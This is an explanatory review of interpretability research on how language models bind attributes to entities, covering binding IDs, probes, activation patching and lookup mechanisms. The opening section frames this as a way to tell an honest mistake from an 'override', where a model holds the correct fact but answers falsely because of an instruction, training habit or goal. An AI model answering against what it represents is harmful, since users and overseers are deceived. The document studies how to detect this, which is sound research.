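# Variable binding in neural networks and what it can show about honesty

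## The binding problem and the question about honesty

Variable binding means representing an attribute or role as belonging to one entity and not to another that is also present. An entity is the thing described, such as a person. An attribute is a property of it, such as a job, and a role is the part it plays in an event. A language model needs binding for almost any text with two people in it. Suppose a model is given the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and then the question "Is Laura a nurse?", and it answers "Yes". The two sentences come from *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025).

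The answer is a false affirmation, meaning that the model answered yes to a statement that contradicts its context, the text it is being asked about. This could have happened in four ways. The model may have paired the names and jobs wrongly while reading, so that Laura was paired with the nurse's job from the start (an *encoding error*). It may have paired them correctly but retrieved Greg's job instead of Laura's when the question came (a *lookup error*). The right job may have been available when the model answered but had no effect on the output, although nothing favoured a false answer (an *unused binding*). Or the right job may have been available, but an instruction, a habit from training or a goal made the answer differ from it (an *override*).

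The answer "Yes" is consistent with all four. Asking more questions helps a little for someone who sees only outputs. If the model then answers that Greg is the physicist, a swap during reading looks more likely than a single retrieval error. But a model instructed to swap the two jobs would give the same pair of answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations.

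This matters for honesty because only an override could make the answer anything like a lie, while the other cases are mistakes. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that language models represent their context faithfully even when their answers depart from it. If that is right, a researcher who could read the pairings inside a model could tell whether it got Laura's job wrong or had it right and answered otherwise. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from small open models and artificial sentences, partly because the methods need access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders often lack for commercial systems.

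### Why pairing is a problem at all

Imagine a network with one detector for each name and one for each job. After it processes the text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, four detectors are on: Greg, Laura, nurse and physicist. The same four are on after "Greg is a physicist. Laura is a nurse." No later stage, however sophisticated, could distinguish the two texts, because its input would be identical. Word order distinguishes them on the page, but the network has to represent that distinction internally, and a list of what is present doesn't preserve it. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with fruit. A representation that registers red, green, apple and pear could stand for a red apple and a green pear, or for a green apple and a red pear. This problem is known in the literature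 as the superposition catastrophe.

One can put a number on what the list leaves out. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, work with images, but their definitions carry over to text. They distinguish a feature code F, which records which features occur in a scene, from an object code O, which records which combinations of features occur. The binding information in a representation Z is then the mutual information I(O; Z), the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O. Some of those bits may come merely from knowing the features, so they also define a version that takes F as given. Because O determines F, it comes down to a subtraction:

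I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Suppose Greg and Laura have one job each, and both pairings are equally likely beforehand. Someone who knows F knows both names and both jobs but not who has which job, so they are missing exactly one bit. The network of detectors has no information about which pairing is correct. A network that binds correctly represents the full bit, which is all that someone who knows the names and jobs still needs to answer "Is Laura a nurse?"

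One fix is to add a detector for every pairing, such as one for Greg-the-nurse and one for Laura-the-physicist. This works for a small, fixed set of names and jobs, but a thousand names and a thousand jobs would require a million detectors, most of them for pairings that never occurred in training.

The binding problem comes from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers asked how a brain that handles colour, shape and motion in separate populations of neurons keeps track of which belong together. In the 1980s it became part of a dispute over whether neural networks can represent structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks could do so only by implementing a symbol system, in which complex representations have parts in the way sentences do. Their example was the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. Labelling each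 person with a role does not help, because the features "John-agent", "Mary-patient", "Bill-agent" and "Sally-patient", together with "loves" and "hates", fit equally well if John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Richer features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would separate the two beliefs, but a network would then need almost as many features as there are sentences in the language.

At least for simple text, later results count against Greff and colleagues' (2020) view that an inability to bind flexibly is the underlying reason neural networks generalise worse than people. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B, an open model of that year, a hundred short contexts that each placed two people in the capitals of two countries. The model chose the right answer for 99 per cent of the questions about the first person and all of those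 about the second, on a measure that compares only the candidate answers and corrects for the model's general preference for some of them. Two pairs in a fixed template is an easy test, but the result is enough to shift the question from whether trained networks can bind to how they do it and when it goes wrong.

### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are vectors that it computes for each new text, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer of the network. The weights can hold the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, since many training texts repeat it. But if a user has just made up two people, Greg and Laura, and said which one is the nurse, the model can represent that pairing only in its activations.

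Many questions require both facts from the context and facts the model has stored. In an example from Feng and Steinhardt, the context says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and the question is which city Bob lives in. To answer, the model has to combine the link between Bob and Thailand, which is in the context, with its stored knowledge that Thailand's capital is Bangkok.

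Facts stated in the context are more practical for studying honesty than facts learned in training. When a model names the wrong capital, it may never have learned the right one, and it is hard to find out what it did learn. In the Greg and Laura example, the text gives the correct answer, so missing knowledge can't explain a false answer, though the model may still have misread the text. An experimenter can also swap the two jobs, leave everything else unchanged and compare the two runs.

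The separation is not perfect. Weights also hold statistical associations, such as the one between women's names and nursing, that can bias an answer away from what the context states. Gender bias is one of the settings in which Feng and colleagues compared a model's answers with the pairings they could read from its activations.

### How a transformer processes the two sentences

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both read the running vector at a token, h, and add their result to it:

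h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Components only add to it, so the stream at any layer equals the initial vector plus everything earlier layers have added, ignoring a rescaling step. A much later layer can therefore use information that an early layer added. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve stored facts.

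An attention head (one of several that run in parallel in each layer) computes a query vector at the current token, and a key vector and a value vector at every token it can attend to. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger the share of that token's value the head writes into the current position. The shares add up to one. If the stream at the end of the question contains something like "looking for Laura's job", a head whose query matches the key at "physicist" can move that word's information to the position where the answer forms.

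In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "Greg" are therefore the same whichever job follows, and the pairing of "Greg" with "nurse" cannot appear before the job's token. Many models represent the pairing by adding a vector, called a binding ID, to the name and to the job to mark them as a pair. When the question comes after the context, the activations over the context do not depend on the question. The model therefore reads the two sentences and looks up Laura's job at different tokens, so researchers can examine encoding errors and lookup errors separately. The answer comes from the residual stream at the last token, which the model converts into a probability for every possible next token.

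### Probes and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. To look for Laura's job, they would run the model on a few thousand texts of the same form, record the activation h at one chosen token and layer, and label each recording with the job the text gave her. They would then fit a function ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the numbers the probe learns and g turns the resulting scores into a prediction. If the probe predicts the right job on texts outside its training set, the activation contains the job in a form that a linear readout can recover. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and reporting how much better the real probe performs, a difference they call selectivity.

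Success of this kind shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that has no further effect.

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in particular activations. A researcher runs the model on the text about Greg and Laura and saves the activations, then does the same with a text of the same form about other people and jobs, for example one in which the second person is a lawyer. The researcher replaces the activations at "physicist" with those from "lawyer", leaves the rest of the context unchanged and asks for Laura's job. If the model answers "lawyer", the activations at that token carry the job the model uses to answer. Feng and Steinhardt did this with their people and countries. When they replaced the activations at the first country,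 the model favoured the new country's capital for the first person and still gave the correct capital for the second.

The two methods can disagree, as Huang and Chang (2025) show with a very small example in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count simple shapes until it made no errors. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the patch of a single object with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But when they replaced that patch's activation in a one-object image with the activation from a two-object image, the model still answered "one". In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but the same replacement changed the answer from "one" to "two". Their explanation, which they call preliminary, is that by the last layers the count has already moved to a separate summary token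 from which the model answers, so the accurate copies at the object patches are no longer used.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the warning against assuming that a model uses any information that can be read from its activations to work from 2019 and a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues. They removed the information that a probe had found in a model's activations and measured how the model's performance changed. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

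A similar gap appears in binding itself. *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small models that had to report the shape of the right-hand of two objects. A linear probe recovered that shape almost perfectly throughout training, but after training the models gave the left-hand shape in up to 87 per cent of the cases where the two differed. Changing the left-hand object also strongly affected their answers. The paper does not call the correct shape "present but unused", because a more flexible decoder had trouble recovering the components of the scene in a further test.

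Patching can also leave the answer unchanged when an activation is relevant, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. If the answer does change, the activation matters, but the change doesn't show what information it carries, so researchers usually want both kinds of evidence.

Suppose a probe recovers "physicist" as Laura's job from the same run in which the model answered "Yes". *Legible Failures* (2026) reports similar wrong answers on artificial prompts, with the correct pairing still readable. The probe's result would count against an encoding error, but the model could still have looked up Greg's job instead, the correct item might have had no effect on the output, or the model might have been instructed to answer falsely. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to intervene on the activations between the question and the answer, and know which answer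 the model's instructions and training favored.

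## How language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

Feng and Steinhardt introduced binding IDs in 2023. On their account, a binding ID works as a label shared by an entity and its attribute. If a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, "Greg" and "nurse" share one label, and "Laura" and "physicist" share another. The labels carry no information about the people or the jobs, so the model would use the same two for a text about Carl the baker and Ana the pilot.

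Most of the original evidence comes from LLaMA-30B, now an old model. Later papers still describe a label but differ from the original account on what it contains.

### Binding IDs as vectors

Feng and Steinhardt number the pairs from zero. If entity e and attribute a belong to pair k, their hypothesis is that the activations at the two tokens are sums:

at the entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

at the attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

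The f vectors carry the content, meaning which person or which job it is. The b vectors are the two halves of binding ID k. The halves can be different vectors, as long as later layers treat them as a match. For the two sentences about Greg and Laura this gives:

at "Greg": f_E(Greg) + b_E(0)

at "nurse": f_A(nurse) + b_A(0)

at "Laura": f_E(Laura) + b_E(1)

at "physicist": f_A(physicist) + b_A(1)

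When asked for Laura's job, the model would find that Laura has ID 1 and retrieve the content of the attribute with the same ID. On this account, the model makes an encoding error if it assigns the wrong ID to "nurse" or "physicist", and a lookup error if the IDs are correct but it fails to match them.

### Tests on LLaMA-30B

Feng and Steinhardt ran their main experiments on texts about two people in two capitals. They changed some of the model's activations for each text and froze the rest.

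If a token's activations hold only its content and its ID, then activations from one text should work in another, as long as they come from the same place in the order. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. They tested it by replacing the first country, as described earlier, and also by replacing the first person and the first country together. After the second replacement, the model answered questions about the new person with the new country's capital. When asked about the old person, whose activations were gone, it spread its probability about evenly over the candidates. They had to replace the activations at both the name and the token right after it, because both carried the ID.

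Position appears to have little effect on which country the model pairs with which name. To test whether the model simply pairs each country with the nearest name, the researchers changed where tokens appeared to be without changing their activations. This is possible because LLaMA uses rotary position embeddings, which apply position when attention compares a query with a key instead of adding it to the residual stream. The researchers gradually shifted the positions of the two names until the names had traded places, then did the same with the two countries. If position determined the pairing, the answers should have switched. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a small effect, making whichever country came later somewhat more likely as an answer to either question. Since this effect favours a country regardless of who lives there, the researchers treat it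 as a bias and correct for it.

The third experiment tested the addition itself. Nobody can read b_A(0) directly, because the activations contain only the sum of content and ID. The difference between two IDs is easier to get:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

They estimated Δ_A(1) from 500 samples by subtracting the average activation at the first country from the average at the second. The countries vary from sample to sample, so their content roughly cancels, leaving whatever systematically distinguishes a second-mentioned country from a first-mentioned one. They then added Δ_A(1) to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the IDs and leave the countries unchanged. They did the same for the names with a separate difference vector. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

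| Question about | No change | Country IDs swapped | Name IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy fell to near zero because the model gave each person the other one's city almost every time. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, the model would have guessed between the two cities and been right about half the time. Swapping the IDs of both the people and the cities made them match again and restored the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

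The model also uses the swapped pairings in further reasoning. In a harder version on LLaMA-65B, the text stated that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France, the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, and the model had to name the colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy was 0.73 for the first person and 0.79 for the second. Swapping the IDs on one side lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.28, about what we would expect if the model reasoned from the reversed text with its usual error rate.

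These results are strong evidence that the vectors control the answer on this task. They also show that an experimenter can cause misbinding by changing only a label, though they don't establish that the mistakes models make without intervention arise the same way.

### The binding subspace

Random vectors do not work as binding IDs, so Feng and Steinhardt tested which vectors do. They used LLaMA-13B, a smaller model that took less compute to run. They gave both entity-attribute pairs in a text the same ID, which reduced the model to guessing. Then they added a new candidate ID to each pair, keeping the first candidate fixed and varying the second across a grid of combinations of two known difference vectors.

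Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two candidates were close together, but the model answered well again when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the IDs it normally uses. So valid IDs seem to fill a continuous region, the binding subspace, in which distance determines how well the model can tell two pairs apart. This suggests that misbinding could arise naturally if a long or repetitive text gave two people nearby IDs. The model could then confuse their attributes even though it had represented every name and job correctly.

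The IDs also transfer between tasks. Using texts with three pairs, researchers erased the IDs on the capitals task and added difference vectors estimated on another task. Vectors from the capitals task itself gave an accuracy of 0.88, while adding random vectors or none gave about 0.3, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing.

| Task that supplied the vectors | Accuracy on capitals |
|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.88 |
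| Both names first, then both countries, with "respectively" | 0.87 |
| Which food each person likes | 0.80 |
| Which shape has which colour | 0.71 |
| Short biographies, from which the model infers a job | 0.47 |

The result for "respectively" shows that the ID doesn't just mark a shared clause, because the name and its country are not in the same clause there. The low figure for biographies is hard to interpret because a biography runs over many tokens and the method estimates the attribute's vector from only one of them. The estimate may therefore be poor even if the model uses the same kind of ID.

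In the Pythia and LLaMA families, the interventions worked better as models got larger, and only the sufficiently large models showed the mechanism clearly.

Feng and Steinhardt also report a case in which a model did not use binding IDs. The task was to classify a film review by choosing a letter, and the text listed the options before the review, for example C for "Negative" and A for "Positive". LLaMA-30B could not do this, so they used Tulu-13B, a model with additional training on following instructions. They copied in activations from a text with the two letters swapped, but only at the last piece of each option word ("ative" or "itive") and the white space after it. Both texts had the same words at those places, in the same order. After the copying, the model almost completely switched to the other letter for each option. This would not have happened if the copied activations held only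 the option and its binding ID, so the model had stored the letter itself there, which they call direct binding. This is a single task on a single model, but a tool that looks only for matching IDs would have missed the pairing.

### What the label contains

A label that "carries no information" about people or jobs must still differ between the first pair and the second. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the label mostly contains order of mention.

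One study used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, followed by a question about one of them. A text might begin "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", with a map in the third box. The researchers collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction sorted the boxes by order of mention. When the researchers moved the activation for Box Z one step along that direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone. After two steps it answered the map, and further steps moved the answer down the list, although the model sometimes repeated or skipped an item.

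This is compatible with position independence because the two experiments concern different quantities, order and token position. Feng and Steinhardt changed where a token appears to be after the model had already computed its activations. If those activations already mark an entity as second, the mark moves with them. Dai and colleagues also tested whether their direction tracks distance from the start of the text by adding filler of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", at the beginning. This shifts every later token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with token position.

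The original experiments could not have distinguished an arbitrary label from a count of pairs. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their vectors by comparing items mentioned second with items mentioned first, and in their texts the first person always goes with the first attribute, even in the sentences with "respectively".

Researchers who read bindings from a model need to know whether a label means "these belong together" or only "this came second". Dai and colleagues tested texts that mention items without relating them, such as seeing an apple and, somewhere else, Box E. The apple and the box still had matching order values, with a correlation only slightly lower than in the texts that paired them. A researcher who took matching labels as proof of a binding would conclude that the model represents the apple as being in Box E, although the text doesn't put it there. Matching labels are therefore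 evidence of a binding only if the researcher knows independently that the text relates the two items.

Dai and colleagues examined activations only in the question, so the 2024 paper does not explain how the model records order while it reads the text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, the follow-up by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), looks at the text itself and at people with several attributes each. One example gives the birthplace and current city of both Sean and Jose. A single count is not enough there, because Jose's birthplace and current city would get the same number.

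Researchers found that in the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the activation at each city encodes two indices, one for the person and one for the relation. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations form a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of person and relation. When they moved a city's activation across the plane, the model's score for that city as the answer to a question was highest in the cell for the person and relation in the question. Disturbing the activations along these directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

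Another experiment shuffled the order in which the text gave the second and third person's attributes. A readout trained on unshuffled texts still worked fairly well on shuffled ones, and vice versa, explaining around 80 per cent of the variance in the indices. So the relation index seems to follow the order in which the text first introduces each relation, even when the order later changes, which makes it more like a label than a count of words.

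The follow-up complicates the idea that all tasks share one binding subspace. A readout trained on one subject area, such as cities, worked unevenly on others. It improved after Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by the average difference between the two areas. But they computed that shift separately for each cell of the grid, so the correction already uses some of the information it is supposed to help recover. Feng and Steinhardt's transfer result does not depend on such a correction, because they moved only differences between IDs, which cancel any constant offset between two tasks.

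*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of binding in language models commonly find a reliance on order, independent of content. But *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it also use two other mechanisms alongside positional lookup. Lexical lookup uses the identity of the entity in the question, and reflexive lookup uses the identity of the answer itself.

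The 2024 experiments also covered Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a model with extra training on code. With the 2025 and 2026 work included, researchers have tested some version of the label account on open models released well after LLaMA-30B. The later papers test related claims with their own methods and do not exactly repeat the 2023 interventions. The later models are also small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the texts are still artificial. Dai and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their texts in a more natural style, but they say they have not established how far the grid applies to text that people wrote.

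### Adding and multiplying

Researchers worked out how a network could bind with vectors long before anyone looked inside a language model. Smolensky (1990) proposed one method in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that networks cannot represent structure. In this method, a structure has slots, each with a filler. To bind a filler to a slot, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the slot's vector, which gives a table of products called a tensor product. Adding these tables together gives the representation of the whole structure.

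Take Greg and Laura as the slots and their jobs as the fillers, with these small vectors:

Greg = (1, 0), Laura = (0, 1), nurse = (1, 2), physicist = (3, 1)

Binding the nurse's job to Greg and the physicist's to Laura, and adding the two tables, gives

T = nurse ⊗ Greg + physicist ⊗ Laura = [1 3; 2 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. With the jobs the other way round the result is [3 1; 1 2]. The two texts therefore get different representations, whereas simply adding the four vectors would give the same total for both. To recover Laura's job, one multiplies T by Laura's vector:

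T · Laura = nurse × (Greg · Laura) + physicist × (Laura · Laura) = nurse × 0 + physicist × 1 = (3, 1)

Recovery is exact here because Greg's and Laura's vectors are perpendicular. If Greg · Laura were 0.3 instead of 0, the same multiplication would return the physicist's vector plus 0.3 times the nurse's. A different multiplier can still recover the physicist's vector exactly as long as the slots' vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others.

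Binding IDs are added to the content vectors at this stage, with no multiplication, and this works only because a transformer keeps the four activations from the Greg and Laura text at separate tokens. Summing those activations would give the same total whichever job went with whom, because the sum would contain the same content vectors and the same IDs. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of binding schemes, distinguishes schemes that put the relation inside one vector from those that, like binding IDs, put it in the match between two.

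The tensor product fits in a single representation, but it is a large table. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the full table would have almost 17 million entries. As Wattenberg and Viégas explain, most practical versions compress the table back to the original size, which introduces some error when reading it.

Feng and Steinhardt's third experiment gives some evidence that a model uses addition rather than a tensor product at the token of an attribute. Under addition, changing the ID from 0 to 1 shifts the activation by the same vector for every country. Under a tensor product, the shift is the country's vector multiplied by the change in the ID's vector, so France and Thailand would need different shifts. One average shift worked for nearly all the countries, as expected under addition, but it would also work well under a tensor product if all the country vectors had a large part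 in common.

Models may bind words to roles differently at the end of a sentence, where one token often has to summarise who did what to whom. Plain addition of vectors would lose that information. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied the full stop after sentences such as "the actor will see the chef." They fitted a model that takes the tensor product of each word's vector and a vector for its grammatical slot (subject, verb or object), then maps the result linearly to the size of the activation. This fit explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B.

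They then used such fits to imitate patching. They added the change that the fit predicted for a different subject to the activation from one sentence. This affected the model's answers almost exactly as ordinary patching did, with correlations above 0.999. This is an easier test than building the activation from nothing, because the fit supplied only the difference between two sentences and the rest of the activation was real. All the sentences had the same form, so the experiment did not test what happens when grammar varies.

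*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports a related result in a model that had learned the board game Othello. Separate linear probes could already read the contents of each square. The paper shows that one set of vectors for squares, another for colours and a matrix that combines them can reproduce those probes. Linear directions that look unrelated can therefore share a tensor product structure.

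Attention brings the two schemes closer together than they first seem. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that keys act as slots, values act as fillers, and attention retrieves a filler by comparing the query with the keys. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiments, but a line of algebra supports the comparison. Leave out the step that makes the attention shares add up to one, and a head's output for query q is

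Σ (k_j · q) v_j = (Σ v_j ⊗ k_j) · q

where k_j and v_j are the key and value at token j. The right-hand side is exactly Smolensky's recovery operation on a sum of tensor products. The model never has to store the large table, because it keeps the keys and values at their own tokens and multiplies only when a question comes. If the keys contain binding IDs and the values contain jobs, then labels that the model attached by addition do the work of a tensor product at lookup.

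The omitted step gives more of the attention to the better match. If only "nurse" and "physicist" are candidates and their match scores differ by d, the better match gets 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) of the attention. A difference of 3 gives it about 95 per cent, and a difference of zero gives each job half. This would explain why Feng and Steinhardt's model guessed when two IDs were close together. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads compare IDs in this way, but their experiments do not identify the heads.

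### How binding IDs emerge in training

Nobody programs binding IDs into a model, so they have to come from training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested what kind of training produces them. They trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 Small architecture on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens instead of these words, and every sequence had new pairings, so the model could not learn that a particular name goes with a particular trait.

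To check for binding IDs, the researchers averaged the activations at the final name over many questions about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and swapped one average for the other. They estimated the averages on half of the names and tested on the other half. The flip rate is how often the model then gives the other person's attribute. It was 100 per cent with varied training data but 23 per cent with a vocabulary of only five tokens, presumably because a model can learn the answers for so few combinations without a general way of pairing names with attributes.

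They also varied how much a token's identity revealed about its function. In one condition, any token could be an entity or an attribute. In another, half of the tokens were always entities in training and half were always attributes, and the flip rate fell to 44 per cent. They swapped the two groups after training for tests of this kind, so the lower rate may reflect a failure to apply IDs to tokens in an unfamiliar function as well as a failure to develop them. Ordinary language is closer to the second condition, since a word like "Laura" is usually a person's name and rarely an attribute such as a job. Pretrained models still have binding IDs, perhaps because their vocabulary is much larger and their training text more varied.

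A plain MLP with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. It can't be using the mechanism exactly as Feng and Steinhardt described it, because it merges all the tokens into one vector from the start. Li and Webb say that how an MLP implements this is an open question. In their task the ID is also the same as order of mention, so the experiment shows that a label for "first pair" or "second pair" emerges and controls the answer, but not what else the label might contain.

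They did not report when in training the IDs appear on this task, but they did measure timing on a related task, in which the model continues patterns of the form ABA or ABB. With a vocabulary of 50, the 12-layer model reached 95 per cent accuracy while the corresponding flip rate was still zero, and the abstract mechanism took about 6.5 times as long to appear. Until then the model relied on simple token statistics. With a vocabulary of 500 or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together. If binding follows the same course, a model could answer questions about Greg and Laura correctly before it has any binding IDs.

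Two studies tracked when binding develops in small transformers that learned to handle variables in code-like text. In *Assign and Add* (2026), the model learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock) during the first 5,000 training steps. The circuit that fetches the number assigned to a variable then appeared abruptly, between steps 5,300 and 5,400. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a slower process, in which the model first learned shortcuts tied to particular lines of the program and later built a general mechanism on top of them. The model kept using the shortcuts after the general mechanism had formed, so a trained model can have a working method for binding and still produce some of its answers by other means.

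## How a model looks up a bound attribute

To answer a question about Laura's job, a model has to find the right place in its context and copy a word from it. If binding IDs mostly record order of mention, the model could do this by counting. Laura is the second person, so the answer is the second job. Studies with two or three pairs supported this explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, ICLR 2026) tested it on lists of up to 20. Counting explained the answers near the start and end of a list but not in the middle, where the models also relied on two other kinds of lookup.

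### Three kinds of lookup

Suppose a model is given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?" In positional lookup, the model finds that "pie" is in the second clause and retrieves the name from that clause. In lexical lookup, it uses the word "pie" itself to retrieve the name from whichever clause contains that word. In reflexive lookup, it uses a vector that comes from the token "Ann" and points back to it, which lets attention find that token again.

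The pointer is necessary because attention only runs backwards. The activations at "Ann" can't record the "pie" that follows, so a search for a name marked "pie" would find nothing. Instead, while reading the context, the model copies the pointer to "Ann" forward to the token "pie". When "pie" comes up again in the question, the model looks back at the first "pie", retrieves the pointer and uses it to find "Ann". The model doesn't need these steps to answer "What does Ann love?", because "pie" comes after "Ann" and the activations at "pie" can record whose food it is. Similar pointers appear in research on how models track what characters in a story believe.

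The researchers checked this by blocking attention between chosen tokens in gemma-2-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model. Each context described which object was in which box. For "What is in Box B?", the answer comes before the queried word in the context, so the model should need the pointer. In layers 8 to 12, blocking attention from "Box B" in the question to "Box B" in the context and the token after it cut accuracy to 6 per cent. For "Which box is the medicine in?", the answer comes after the queried word. Accuracy was still 90 per cent when they blocked attention from "medicine" in the question to every object and box in the context, at every layer.

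### Telling the mechanisms apart

In an ordinary text, all three kinds of lookup lead to the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of texts for which patching would produce a different answer for each kind of lookup.

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
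| Paired text | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

They patched the residual stream at the last token of the question from the paired text into the original one. They did this at the last layer before the model fetches its answer, when the vector should hold directions for finding a word rather than the word itself. The model then followed directions from one text inside the other:

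- "Jam" would indicate positional lookup. The paired question was about the second clause, and the second clause of the original text contains jam.
- "Ale" would indicate lexical lookup, because the paired question was about Ann, who loves ale in the original text.
- "Pie" would indicate reflexive lookup, because the pointer leads to "pie", which also occurs in the original text.
- "Tea", the correct answer to the original question, would mean that the patch had no effect.

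Another possible explanation for "pie" is that the model had already fetched the answer and the patch carried the word itself across. To test this, the researchers changed the paired text so that Ann loves cod, a word that appears nowhere in the original. If the patch carried the answer, the model would still say "cod", but if it carried a pointer, the original text would have no "cod" for it to point to. gemma-2-2b-it did not answer with the absent word when they patched the chosen layer, but did when they patched one layer later. The model can therefore give an answer that is missing from its context, so its failure to do so at the earlier layer is good evidence for a pointer. Blocking attention to a word that was present had the same effect as leaving it out.

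### Long lists

The nine models came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks all used templated sentences, for example about who played which kind of music on which instrument. All nine models ran two of the tasks, and only gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it ran all ten.

With 20 clauses, positional lookup determined the patched answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers when it pointed to the middle. Some of the other answers were the words that lexical or reflexive lookup predicted. The rest matched none of the three predictions but mostly came from clauses close to the one that positional lookup pointed to. Reflexive lookup was stronger when the answer came first in its clause, lexical lookup was stronger when it came last, and both contributed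 when it was in between, which is consistent with the argument about backward-only attention.

The 20 per cent figure comes from patches that deliberately made the three signals disagree, so it does not measure the model's accuracy. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, gemma-2-2b-it consistently gave the answer that both signals indicated. In a replication, *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B ten clauses, and it answered questions about them with more than 98 per cent accuracy. They sorted the correctly answered questions by whether patching between them gave the result that positional lookup predicts. It mostly did for questions about the first three clauses and the last one, and mostly did not for the fourth to the ninth. The model therefore answered questions about the middle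 clauses correctly even though its positional signal there was poor.

Longer lists also contain more tokens, so length alone might have blurred the positions. The original experiment included shorter lists padded with filler to the length of the 20-clause ones, and the results stayed close to those without padding. The number of clauses the model has to keep apart matters most. Probe results supported this. The probes could easily identify the first and last clauses by position, but the middle ones overlapped, and the overlap grew with the number of clauses.

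*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. Zhou gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear" and measured how the activation at the end of the question changes when the question is about Bob instead of Alice. Averaging this change over many lists gives a vector that roughly represents moving one fact further down the list. Adding such vectors to the activations for questions about new four-fact lists, with new names and foods, moved the answer to the intended fact in 84 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never had this effect.

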